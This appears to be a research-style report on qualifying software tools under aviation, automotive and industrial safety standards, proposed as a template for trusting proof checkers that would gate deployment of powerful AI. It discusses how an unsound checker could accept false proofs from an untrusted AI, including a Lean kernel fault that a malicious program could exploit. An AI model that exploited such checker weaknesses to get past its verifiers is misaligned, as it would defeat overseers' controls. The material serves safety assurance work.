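# Software tool qualification in DO-330, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 as a template for AI proof checkers

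## Why a rule that demands proof needs a trusted checker

Tool qualification means producing evidence that people can trust a software tool for a stated use without rechecking its output. The practice comes from industries where faulty software can kill. Engineers who write software for flight controls, brakes or chemical plant shutdown systems rely on compilers, test generators and code analysers, and a fault in one of those tools can put an error into the product or hide an existing one. Three standards set out the evidence engineers must produce: DO-330 for aircraft, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61508 for industrial systems in general.

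Since 2023 several AI researchers have proposed that powerful AI systems should run only with a machine-checked proof that they are safe. Such a rule would rely heavily on the program that checks the proof, so regulators would need a method for deciding whether to trust it. The three standards are the obvious place to look for one.

### A small proof and its checker

Suppose a machine starts at speed 0, and once a second its controller replaces the current speed *s* with either *s* + 2 or 10, whichever is smaller. The claim is that the speed never exceeds 10. A formal proof is an argument written out so fully that each step follows from a fixed rule. Leaving out the arithmetic, this one has three lines:

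1. The starting speed, 0, is at most 10.
2. If *s* is at most 10, then the smaller of *s* + 2 and 10 is at most 10.
3. So the speed is at most 10 at every second (by induction, from lines 1 and 2).

A proof checker is a program that reads a complete proof like this one and accepts or rejects it. It needs no information about machines. At line 3, it looks up the rule of induction, which requires a starting case and a step from each second to the next. It then confirms that lines 1 and 2 supply them.

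Finding a proof is a separate job from checking one, and usually much harder. A theorem prover is a program that helps find proofs. *The internals of Lean* (van Doorn, 2024) distinguishes proof assistants, in which the user writes both the statement and the proof, from automated theorem provers, which look for a proof on their own and may fail. "Theorem prover" commonly covers both, and many such programs contain a proof checker. The proof checker in Lean, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) calls the most popular prover among mathematicians, is called the kernel. Lean also has a rich editor and a syntax that users can extend. According to *What is the kernel?*, its designers kept the kernel separate from these features so that people can verify a finished proof without trusting the code that implements them. This principle is known as the de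 Bruijn criterion, after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course page, describes the goal as concentrating trust "in code and rules small enough to inspect".

People need the kernel to be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal methods, contains the same requirement. *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from AdaCore, which sells tools for safety-critical software, says a sound analysis should "never assert that the property holds when in fact it does not".

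If we remove the cap from the controller, the new speed is always *s* + 2. Line 2 becomes the claim that *s* + 2 is at most 10 whenever *s* is at most 10, which is false for *s* = 9. A sound checker rejects the proof, but a checker whose programmer forgot to make it test the second premise of an induction would accept it. People relying on that checker would read "proved", and after six seconds the machine would be running at 12.

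A checker can also make the opposite error and reject the good proof of the capped controller. The machine then stays off until the engineers find another proof or repair the checker. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes checkers that AI agents built for the output of untrusted solvers. These checkers read proof certificates, which are records of why a claim holds, produced by one tool so that a simpler one can check them. The paper openly accepts that a checker may reject a correct certificate, saying that this "costs coverage, never soundness".

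False rejections are also harmful. If the proof concerns a repair to a dangerous system, the danger lasts until someone fixes the checker. But people notice a rejection, whereas a false acceptance looks exactly like a correct one. A false acceptance can also lead to others, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one false theorem can be enough to prove any other false statement. The release notes of Lean (2026) record the repair in July of a kernel fault that let a malicious program do this.

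### Proposals that make deployment depend on proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a global industry standard that would require computer hardware to run only proof-carrying code. Proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s, comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. AI would first discover useful algorithms and rewrite them in this form. Tegmark and Omohundro put nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, followed by the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make those chips.

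Their legal model is drug approval. Just as a drug company must satisfy government experts before it sells a medicine, an AI developer would have to satisfy safety standards, but enforcement would be automatic. The law would require providers of powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code with a proof of compliance. People would keep control of the specification, with AI assistance. AI could write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker".

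Tegmark and Omohundro give two reasons for relying so heavily on proof. First, even a superintelligent system cannot prove a falsehood, and proofs are easy to check; they cite a checker for the Metamath system written in 300 lines of Python. Second, they argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. Real computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it.

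The Gödel argument is a weaker guide for regulators than it looks. A proof may exist but be far too long for anyone to find, so a developer's failure to produce one is poor evidence of danger. An accepted proof is much more informative, but only if the checker is sound. The first reason, that no system can prove a falsehood, also depends on a sound checker, because this fact about logic protects people only where a program implements the logic correctly.

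*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, widened the idea into a family of approaches with three common parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. One of the paper's nearer-term examples is a language model that translates software from C into Rust. The specification requires that the old and new programs behave equivalently and that the new one lacks certain classes of security hole. The world model consists of limits on the inputs and on what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe if it exceeds some threshold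 of risk or capability.

Their paper uses "verifier" broadly. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through ad hoc testing at level 1 and various kinds of automated attack, up to a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for humans to read and check. Strong guarantees start at level 8. They argue in a footnote that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that no human could follow, and people then need to understand only that code. This argument matters because it allows the AI system and the proof to be incomprehensible, provided that the checker is correct.

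Dalrymple and colleagues do allow for other things going wrong. If the world model errs with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, they note, then a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ε at one in ten thousand and *n* at 1,000, that comes to about 90 per cent. The formula takes the proof itself for granted, and offers no discount for a checker that accepted it by mistake. (It also takes for granted that the specification says what people meant, which is a separate difficulty.)

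The political prospects for such a regime have worsened. In early 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, published plans for a programme to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on this "less likely" and reports that the agency has moved £18 million from machine learning to verification tooling. Ammann also considers it an open problem how a regulator could rely on a vendor's safety case, since an outsider needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in question.

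A law that demanded proof would need a checker that accepts only valid proofs about the exact system the developer will deploy and the exact specification the regulator has set. The regulator would also need evidence that the checker does this before it checks its first proof, and that evidence could not rest on the word of a developer who gains from an acceptance.

Recent proposals barely explain how a verifier would get that approval. Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* returns to the idea of "provable contracts", under which an action goes ahead only if its proof checks. It suggests that bodies like the US standards agency NIST could write contracts for many users to share, but doesn't specify who would approve the checking program. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that a named authority publish a rule φ that a computer can decide. An AI output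 *y* for an input *x* complies exactly when φ(*x*, *y*) = 1. Whoever acts on the output must first check the proof with an independent validator and record the proof, the time and the validator's version in a permanent ledger. If the validator later turns out to be faulty, auditors can use the ledger to trace the decisions it let through, but the ledger gives no reason to trust the validator beforehand.

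*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys American laws and bills on the independent evaluation of AI. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets a state agency designate organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods for evaluating AI, but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut's pilot programme can select up to five such organisations, and Illinois will require annual third-party audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A federal bill would have the Department of Commerce license evaluators, who would assess those developers every six months. These measures all concern the people and organisations that do the evaluating, and as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, none sets a test that proof-checking software must pass.

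### Three things called an "AI verifier"

Software that goes by the name "AI verifier" comes in very different kinds, and a rule that suits one could be useless for another.

A *checker of AI-written proofs* is ordinary software, such as the Lean kernel, that applies fixed rules to a finished proof. The AI is not part of the checker, and the proof could be about a bridge or a prime number.

A *neural network verifier* is also ordinary software, but it checks the AI itself. It takes a trained network and a property and tries to establish that the property holds. A typical property might be that the network still recognises a stop sign when every pixel of the photograph changes by up to some small amount. The verifier isn't given a finished proof, so it has to find the answer itself, which is hard, as well as get it right.

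A *learned judge* is an AI model that rates the output or plans of another system. Dalrymple and colleagues describe something close to this at level 2 of their scale for specifications, where a black-box AI system interprets safety rules written in ordinary language. A learned judge has no fixed rules of inference against which anyone could check its verdict. It can be more or less accurate on test cases, but soundness in the strict sense has no clear meaning until someone formally defines what counts as a false acceptance.

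### When a tool needs qualifying

In aviation, according to AdaCore, a tool needs qualifying when it automates, reduces or eliminates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Evidence about the tool then replaces the missing check. If a team runs an analyser over its code but a colleague still reviews every line, the analyser needs no qualification. If the team drops the review because the analyser found nothing, the analyser must be qualified. AdaCore also insists that a tool is "qualified" only within a specific project and for a specific purpose, and that a vendor's off-the-shelf product is at most "qualifiable".

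Under this rule, an AI system that writes proofs needs no qualification as long as a checker goes through every proof afterwards, but the checker needs to be qualified unless people read the proofs too. In 2026 people could hardly read them all. Hales reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September, came to 13 million lines of Lean that AI produced in 11 days. Mathlib, the shared Lean library that more than 700 people have built since 2017, has 2.5 million lines.

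Some projects have a policy that no human reviews proofs. One is *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), which extends from mathematical claims down to hardware designs and relies on the Lean kernel alone to decide whether a proof is valid. Its workflow therefore meets both conditions of the aviation rule by design. Guidance from Lean's developers treats "unaligned AI" as a high-risk case that calls for stricter checking than usual.

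### The product risk scales

How much evidence a tool needs depends partly on the product. A missed error in a cabin entertainment system matters less than one in the flight controls, so engineers grade the product's risk first and then take that grade into account when grading the tool. Each industry has its own scale.

| Scale | Lowest to highest | What sets the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation software level | D to A | The effect of a software fault on the safety of the aircraft |
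| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | A to D | How badly a failure could injure people, how often the driving situation arises, and whether the driver could keep control |
| Industrial safety integrity level (SIL) | 1 to 4 | How reliably a safety function must work to bring the risk down to a tolerable level |

The aviation and car scales use letters in opposite orders. In aviation, level A covers software whose fault could cause the loss of the aircraft, level D covers minor effects, and level E covers software with no effect on safety. In cars, ASIL D is the most demanding grade. The industrial scale assigns each level a range of failure rates. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 corresponds to between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million, and each further level is ten times stricter.

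Testing alone cannot show that software meets such figures. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation on tool qualification, calculates how long software must run without failure to give 95 per cent confidence that it meets a SIL 1 target of one million hours between failures. If *t*<sub>a</sub> is the target and *t* is the failure-free running time, then 0.95 = 1 − e<sup>−*t*/*t*<sub>a</sub></sup>, which makes *t* about three million hours, or some 340 years. A manufacturer with a thousand units in the field could accumulate that in four months, but SIL 4 would require three billion hours. EL-Sayed therefore treats software assessment as qualitative, based on how people specified, built and verified the software. The evidence for tools is largely qualitative too.

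AI has no settled scale of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, as a type of safety integrity level. But those levels classify systems by their capabilities, such as the ability to help with catastrophic misuse, while an aviation level applies to a single component with a specific job in a particular aircraft. A regulator would have to assign the AI system a level before using the existing tables to grade a proof checker. For a system whose failure could kill many people, the natural assumption is the top level of each scale (level A, ASIL D and SIL 4).

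## DO-330: grading a tool by the harm its errors could do

In aviation, a tool's grade depends on two things, the software level and the harm that a fault in the tool could do. Inserting an error generally counts as worse than missing one.

Section 12.2 of DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets out how to decide whether a tool needs qualifying and at which of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. DO-330, published alongside it in December 2011, lists what the people who build and use the tool must achieve at each level. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the committee made DO-330 a separate document so that other industries could use it. An industry that adopts it must write its own criteria and decide how they determine a tool's level. A regulator of AI could therefore keep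 DO-330's objectives and write a replacement for section 12.2. There is little precedent for this, as *State of the Art in Software Tool Qualification with DO-330* (Ibrahim and Durak, 2021) reports that industries outside aviation seldom use DO-330, mainly because they have their own standards.

Pothon writes that the committee's members thought automated tools could be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. They wanted evidence that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces.

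### Three criteria and five levels

The previous standard, DO-178B of 1992, divided tools into development tools, which could insert an error into the airborne software, and verification tools, which could only fail to detect one. DO-178C instead has three criteria, in which "the applicant" means the company seeking approval.

1. The tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
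2. The tool automates verification, so it could fail to detect an error, and the applicant also uses its output to justify eliminating or reducing something else. That may be a verification process that the tool does not automate, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
3. The tool, within the scope of its intended use, could fail to detect an error.

Criterion 1 covers the old development tools. It also covers a tool that produces no output of its own but could corrupt the data passing through it, according to Zhou, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Airborne software tool qualification analysis and application based on DO-330*. Criteria 2 and 3 split the old verification tools between them. The applicant finds the tool's level by looking up the criterion and the software level together:

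| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when its result also replaces another activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error, when its result replaces nothing else | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

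Under criterion 1, the grade gets stricter as the software level rises. Under criterion 3, it is always TQL-5, so a tool that only looks for errors gets the lightest grade even on level A software. A tool that inserts an error can put it into the product through that single failure, whereas a tool that misses an error does harm only if somebody has already made a mistake. The light grade is reasonable as long as such mistakes are uncommon and the team has other ways of finding them.

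### Why dropping another check raises the grade

Criterion 2 applies when a team gives up those other ways of catching errors. DO-178C deliberately makes checks overlap, and Pothon describes them as a series of filters, where a test may still catch an error that gets past a code review. A team that trusts a tool enough to cancel some other check removes one of these filters.

Lawford, in *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, gives the example of a formal proof that code conforms to its low-level requirements, the detailed ones that programmers code from. If the team claims only that the code conforms, the proof tool falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. If the team also argues that proved code needs no unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, the tool falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4 for software at level A or B.

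The program is identical in both cases, but if it wrongly accepts faulty code, a team that kept its unit tests may still find the fault, while a team that dropped them has lost that chance. Under DO-178B, the tool would have had the same light requirements for both teams. Rapita Systems, a tool vendor, gives a case where the omitted work is less obvious. If a team with a qualified code generator tests its model of the software and uses the results to justify less verification of the generated code, the model-testing tool falls under criterion 2.

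Zhou and colleagues call the choice of criterion a major difficulty, and their own project illustrates it. They built a program to automate tests of the transceiver software in an airliner's weather radar. They placed it under criterion 2 because it could fail to detect an error within its intended use, but that is the wording of criterion 3. The slip was harmless because the radar software was level C, where both criteria lead to TQL-5, but it would have changed the grade on level A software.

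Because the grade depends on the claim, an applicant can lower it by claiming less. Pothon notes that a team without enough evidence for TQL-4 may still qualify the tool at TQL-5 if it keeps the other checks. The team can also raise the grade later. Under section 11.4 of DO-330, it may qualify a tool at TQL-5, keep records while using it, and find that a later check never catches anything the tool missed. It may then propose dropping that check, using the records as part of the case for TQL-4. Ibrahim and Durak write that DO-330 does not accept confidence from past use as a method of qualification. If Pothon is right, that is too strong, though the records still only supplement an existing TQL-5 qualification.

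The records are also ambiguous, because a check that never finds anything may be redundant or may miss the same errors as the tool.

### What a qualification package contains

At the upper levels, a qualification package looks much like the evidence for airborne software. It begins with a plan in which the applicant tells the aviation authority which tool it will use, which level applies and what credit it wants, meaning which DO-178C objectives it will count as met because of the tool.

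The tool operational requirements come next, and set out what the tool must do for its user and in which environment. For the radar test program, Zhou and colleagues included installation, operating modes, failure modes and abnormal inputs. The requirements may leave out functions the user does not need. Somebody must then validate them by checking that they are complete and relevant for the credit the applicant wants. DO-178C has no equivalent step for airborne software, because systems engineers validate that software's requirements elsewhere.

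The developer derives the tool requirements from the operational requirements. The tool requirements must describe every function and feature of the tool, including those this user will never use. If a function has no counterpart in the operational requirements, the developer must analyse it to make sure it does not interfere with the functions that do. The tool requirements also specify how the tool should respond to failures, to prevent wrong output.

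The design turns these requirements into an architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. It must identify the external components the tool relies on, such as file-handling and memory-allocation routines. If the tool's functions have different qualification levels, the design must also describe what keeps a less trusted function from affecting a more trusted one.

The developer then writes tests from the requirements, including robustness tests, which put the tool in abnormal conditions. After delivery, the user tests the installed tool again in the environment where it will run.

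Structural coverage analysis measures how thoroughly the developer's tests exercised the tool's code. There are three standards. Suppose a code generator should delete a calculation only if nothing reads the result *and* the calculation has no side effects, but its programmer wrote "or" instead of "and". Statement coverage requires the tests to reach every line of code, which they can easily do without exposing the mistake. Decision coverage requires each decision to come out both ways. One test where both conditions hold and another where neither holds will satisfy it, and the faulty generator gives the right answer both times. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That forces a test where only one condition holds, and in that test the generator deletes a calculation it should have kept.

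The rest of the package concerns how people did the work. Configuration control records and archives the exact version of the tool that the evidence covers. Independence means that someone other than an item's author checks it. The tool accomplishment summary describes for the authority what the team did and how that compares with the plan.

### From 76 objectives to 14

DO-330 divides this work into numbered objectives, and fewer of them apply at the lower levels. The counts below come from Zhou and colleagues, and Lawford gives the same totals for TQL-4 and TQL-5. The coverage standards come from Ibrahim and Durak.

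| Tool level | Objectives | Of which need independence | Structural coverage of the tool's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQL-1 | 76 | 35 | MC/DC |
| TQL-2 | 74 | 22 | Decision |
| TQL-3 | 70 | 5 | Statement |
| TQL-4 | 38 | 2 | None |
| TQL-5 | 14 | 2 | None |

TQL-3 has almost as many objectives as TQL-1. The main differences are that the number of objectives requiring independence falls from 35 to 5 and the tests can be less thorough. There are also smaller differences; for instance, only TQL-1 requires the tests to exercise each external function that the tool uses.

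The big drop comes at TQL-4. The developer must still write requirements for all of the tool's functions and show that the tool meets them, but no longer needs low-level requirements or structural coverage. Zhou and colleagues list six objectives for verifying the results of coding and integration at TQL-3, and none at TQL-4. This is a modest standard, because DO-330 doesn't require anyone to review an analyser's source code even when a team uses the analyser on level A software and cancels other checks because of it, leaving nobody else to look for its errors.

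TQL-5 requires nothing at all from inside the tool. Six of its 14 objectives concern the tool in use. The team must:

- establish that the tool needs qualifying, and at what level
- write the operational requirements
- install the tool properly
- show that it meets those requirements
- show that the requirements are correct and sufficient
- show that the tool does what the project needs

Two more objectives cover configuration control, two cover quality assurance, and four cover dealings with the authority. One of the last four requires someone to go through the tool's known problems and work out whether they affect its operational requirements. Pothon points out that this objective was new in DO-330 and applies at every level.

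TQL-5 also requires less paperwork. According to *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the bodies that publish the standards, a team needs no separate qualification plan but must put certain information in its general software plan. This includes any considerations that could affect qualification, such as how the team will ensure that the tool is deterministic, meaning that the same input in the same environment always gives the same result.

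Zhou and colleagues estimate that qualifying a tool at TQL-4 or above costs three to ten times as much as at TQL-5, and say that few tools have reached those levels. They recommend starting at TQL-5 and adding documents later if a project needs a higher level.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software confirms that a tool used to develop or verify a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool needs qualifying too, if nobody verifies its output. Pothon explains that this supporting tool needs the same level as the tool it supports if it could introduce an error into that tool, and TQL-5 if it could only miss one. Criterion 2 does not apply to supporting tools, so a developer who drops other checks because of a supporting tool does not have to qualify it at a higher level.

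### Bought-in tools

Most of this assumes that a user states a need and a developer then builds a tool to meet it. But vendors finish a product before a particular customer has written any operational requirements, so Section 11.3 of DO-330 splits the requirements document between vendor and customer. The vendor writes operational requirements for the product as designed, and develops and verifies the tool against them. The customer then adds whatever is specific to the project, including limits on how its engineers may use the tool, and validates the tool against the combined document.

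The vendor and the customer divide the rest of the work in the same way. The vendor is responsible for the design, the code and almost all of the testing. The customer establishes the need for qualification, installs the tool and deals with the authority. Each has planning, configuration control and quality assurance duties for its own share of the work.

Vendors sell their part of the evidence as a qualification kit. Rapita Systems, which sells such kits, warns that they generally do not cover every feature of a tool and advises customers to ask about each feature they intend to rely on. Buying a kit does not transfer responsibility for the tool. Ibrahim and Durak place that responsibility on the organisation that qualifies the tool, because a tool's reliability depends on how people use it.

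At TQL-5 a customer can qualify a tool without the vendor's help, because every objective concerns the user's side. Pothon concedes that the review of known problems is awkward, because usually only the vendor knows about them. At TQL-4 and above, the customer needs the vendor's development records or must produce equivalent evidence itself.

### When the tool or its surroundings change

A team can reuse a qualified tool unchanged only if its version, operational requirements and environment stay the same and the new project does not need a more demanding level. The new project must still declare the tool in its own plan.

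If only the environment changes, for example because the team replaces its workstations, the user has to show that the environment in which the developer tested the tool still represents the new one, and analyse the effect on the operational tests. Pothon considers this probably the most important part of DO-330's guidance on reuse, because the user can do it without going back to the developer.

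If the tool changes, somebody must analyse the impact and identify what to verify again. A project that accepts every new release must repeat this analysis each time, which gives teams a good reason to freeze their tools. But a frozen tool keeps its old faults, and the list of known problems grows as people discover them.

### A code generator and a static analyser on level A software

Suppose a team is writing level A flight-control software. Its engineers draw the control laws as a model, a code generator translates the model into source code, and a static analyser checks that code, without running it, against the project's coding standard.

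If nobody verifies the generated code, the generator falls under criterion 1 and needs TQL-1, which has 76 objectives, 35 of them requiring independence. Pothon calls code generators the main and perhaps only example of a criterion 1 tool, and compares the effort of qualifying one to that of producing the airborne software.

In return, the team can count six DO-178C objectives on the correctness of source code as largely met. It must still analyse the generated code's worst-case running time and memory use, and confirm that the generator processed every input file. The team may also be able to test representative input files once, when it qualifies the generator, instead of repeating some tests for every version of the software, but it must show that the two approaches are equivalent. The qualification gives no assurance about the model. As Pothon puts it, "What is in the model is in the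 code", so even a perfect generator will reproduce an engineer's mistake in the control law.

The analyser takes much less work to qualify. If the team uses it only to check the coding standard, it falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5, which has 14 objectives. If it can also show that the code never divides by zero, and the team drops its tests for this, it falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4, which has 38 objectives.

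The team could also leave the generator unqualified and verify its output by hand. It may still avoid TQL-1 if it uses a qualified tool to verify the output instead. Ibrahim and Durak describe a team that judged TargetLink, a commercial code generator, too difficult to qualify, and instead qualified two tools that verified its output.

DO-330 has an appendix on this arrangement, and Pothon lists the points it raises. The qualified tool has to cover all the verification objectives that apply to the unqualified tool's output, and the team must set it up correctly. No single error should be able to affect both tools, which is a danger if they share a software library. The unqualified tool must also be unable to interfere with the qualified one. These points would apply equally to a regulator who let an untrusted AI system write proofs and relied on a qualified checker to test them. (DO-330 separately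 allows alternative methods of qualification, and Pothon notes that dissimilar tools are among its examples.)

### Standing with the FAA and EASA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts section 12.2 of DO-178C together with DO-330 as a method of tool qualification. It does so in advisory circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), which the FAA lists as active. The circular is not a regulation, and an applicant may propose another means of compliance, but an applicant who uses the circular must follow it in all applicable respects.

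The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which followed two years of work with the FAA and industry associations (Aviation Today, 2017). An alternative must provide an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for the product in question. Under EASA's accompanying guidance, an applicant analysing the impact of modifying its software should also consider any new version of a tool or new use of an old one.

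Both regulators allow some older practice to continue. A company with established DO-178B processes, including those for tools, may keep using them for new software if they have no known deficiencies and it has already used them on a certified product at the same software level or higher. It may not then declare that the software satisfies DO-178C. To make that declaration for its older software, a company must reassess its tools. If it qualified a verification tool under DO-178B and the tool now needs only TQL-5, the old qualification process remains acceptable. If the company relies on the tool to justify dropping other checks on level A or B software, the tool needs TQL-4, and both regulators say the company should requalify it.

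## ISO 26262: grading a tool by whether its errors would be caught

Car makers and their suppliers use much the same tools as aircraft makers, but ISO 26262 grades a tool by whether the team would catch its errors before they reach the car, while the aviation grade depends mainly on what those errors could do. A team working under ISO 26262 can therefore get a less strict grade for a tool by adding a check elsewhere in its process.

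The rules for tools are in clause 11 of Part 8, "Confidence in the use of software tools". *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (Conrad, Sandmann and Munier, 2011) says the clause applies when a task required by the standard relies on a tool working correctly and nobody fully examines the relevant output. Aviation starts from a similar condition. The team first evaluates the tool to assign it a tool confidence level (TCL), then qualifies it if the level is TCL2 or TCL3.

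### Evaluation: two ratings and a table

The first rating is tool impact (TI). A tool gets TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunction could not introduce an error into the safety-related product or leave one undetected, and TI2 in every other case. The second is tool error detection (TD), which rates how confident the team is that safeguards inside the tool or later steps in the process would prevent or detect a malfunction. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 covers everything else.

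| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

ISO 26262 numbers its grades in the opposite direction to aviation: TCL1 is the lightest and requires no qualification, while TQL-1 is the heaviest. Even specialists describe the car grades in contradictory words. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, describes TCL1 as "low confidence", meaning that little confidence in the tool is needed. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* describes it as a high level of confidence, meaning that the team already has that confidence. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, also warns against advertisements for tools that have "achieved" TCL2, because a TCL is a classification rather than something to be achieved.

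A tool is rated TI2 whether it could insert an error or miss one. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association, gives the example of a static analyser that looks for faults such as reading past the end of an array. If no other test targets that kind of fault, the analyser is TCL3, the same as a code generator whose output nobody checks. On level A aircraft software, the generator would need TQL-1 and the analyser only TQL-5 or TQL-4.

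The product's own risk grade, the ASIL, plays no part in the table. It enters only when the team chooses a method of qualification.

### Four ways to qualify a tool

Clause 11 offers four methods. In the table below, "++" means highly recommended and "+" means recommended.

| Method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C, TCL2 | ASIL C, TCL3 | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | ++ | + | + |
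| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Validation of the tool | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Development in accordance with a safety standard | + | + | ++ | ++ |

The TCL3 entries match the 2018 edition as reproduced in Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook from a maker of code generators. The TCL2 entries come from the 2011 edition, as presented in *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a 2013 presentation by the German testing company TÜV SÜD. The compiler vendor TASKING publishes the same TCL2 entries. Siemens, however, writes that the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends development to a safety standard for TCL2 tools, which would change only the ASIL D entry. Apart from that possible change, the recommendations for TCL2 and TCL3 differ only at ASIL C. Whether a tool is TCL1 matters far more, because the team can skip the table for a TCL1 tool.

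The methods are alternatives. Under the general rules in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a team should prefer the more strongly recommended methods and must explain why the method or combination it chose is enough. A "highly recommended" method is therefore not compulsory, and a team working at ASIL D could in principle rely on confidence from use if its explanation was sound.

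*Increased confidence from use* is an argument from the tool's record. The team must show that people have already used the tool for the same purpose, in comparable use cases, with a comparable environment and comparable functional constraints. It needs enough data on how long and how often they used it, an unchanged specification, and a systematic collection of the errors they found. TÜV SÜD points out that these conditions are hard to meet, since tools often change and use cases differ. (A record of ordinary use is also poor evidence against faults that someone deliberately searches for.)

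*Evaluation of the development process* requires an assessor to compare how the vendor built the tool with a suitable national or international standard. In practice, someone has to audit the vendor and repeat the audit for new versions.

*Validation* means testing the tool against its specified requirements. The team must also analyse any errors found and examine how the tool reacts to abnormal operating conditions. Bagnara, who is also chief technology officer of a company that makes analysis tools, says the tests must run in the user's own environment with the exact configuration used in production. This is demanding for tools that process C, because the 1999 version of the language leaves 112 behaviours for each compiler to define. With at least two choices for each, there are more than 2<sup>112</sup> possible dialects, or about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup>. Changing a single compiler option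 can make an analyser examine the wrong program. Bagnara says a proper test suite needs thousands of tests for a checker of coding rules and tens of thousands for a compiler. He estimates that a good qualification kit cuts the user's effort by a factor of ten to a hundred.

Teams also validate formal verification tools this way. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a team that treated its verification tool as a black box and ran it on test cases, reasoning that a subset of the possible cases was enough to show accuracy. This can show that the tool finds violations the team already knows about, but it is weak evidence of soundness, which concerns every possible input. Better test suites help somewhat. The one in *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026), for tools that verify models drawn in the engineering program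 Simulink, covers a limited set of features but tests the exact arithmetic of each type of block.

*Development in accordance with a safety standard* relies on evidence of how the vendor built the tool. According to a note to the table, no safety standard fully applies to tools, so the vendor selects a relevant subset of requirements from one such as ISO 26262, IEC 61508 or DO-178. In 2013, TÜV SÜD knew of no automotive tool that a vendor had developed in full compliance with ISO 26262. Siemens prefers validation, arguing that auditing a process doesn't guarantee that anyone followed it. This is a fair point, though Siemens has an interest in the comparison because it qualifies its own tools by validation.

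Whatever the method, the team writes one document recording the evaluation, with the reasons for the TI and TD ratings, and another recording the qualification.

### The grade belongs to a use

A tool's confidence level (TCL) depends on how its output is checked as well as on the tool itself. ZVEI grades the same code generator under four workflows. The generator is TCL3 if nobody checks the generated code. It is TCL1 if the team fully verifies the code by tests, reviews and static analysis. It is also TCL1 if the team runs a checker made for that generator's output, or generates the code again with a redundant generator and compares the results. By the same logic, a second proof checker could serve as a detection measure for the first.

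A tool keeps the lighter grade, TCL1, only while the check that justified it remains in the toolchain. ZVEI warns that removing a redundant tool may invalidate the argument for TCL1, perhaps long after the people who wrote the argument have moved on. Siemens gives a similar warning about vendors who certify a whole prescribed sequence of tools. The checks in that sequence may justify TCL1, but a customer who uses even a slightly different sequence loses the certification.

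A team therefore needs a way to find out what could go wrong in each use of a tool and what would catch it. *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, presented by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch at the 2012 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, describes one. The team lists its tools and their uses, and decides the impact of each use. It then lists the potential failures, assigns measures that would detect or prevent them, and computes the TCL.

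One example is a set of small programs that package a software release. Zip compresses the files into an archive and could corrupt their contents. If somebody unpacks the archive and uses another program, Diff, to compare the result with the original files, the corruption shows up. Diff can fail too, but here it also helps catch Zip's errors.

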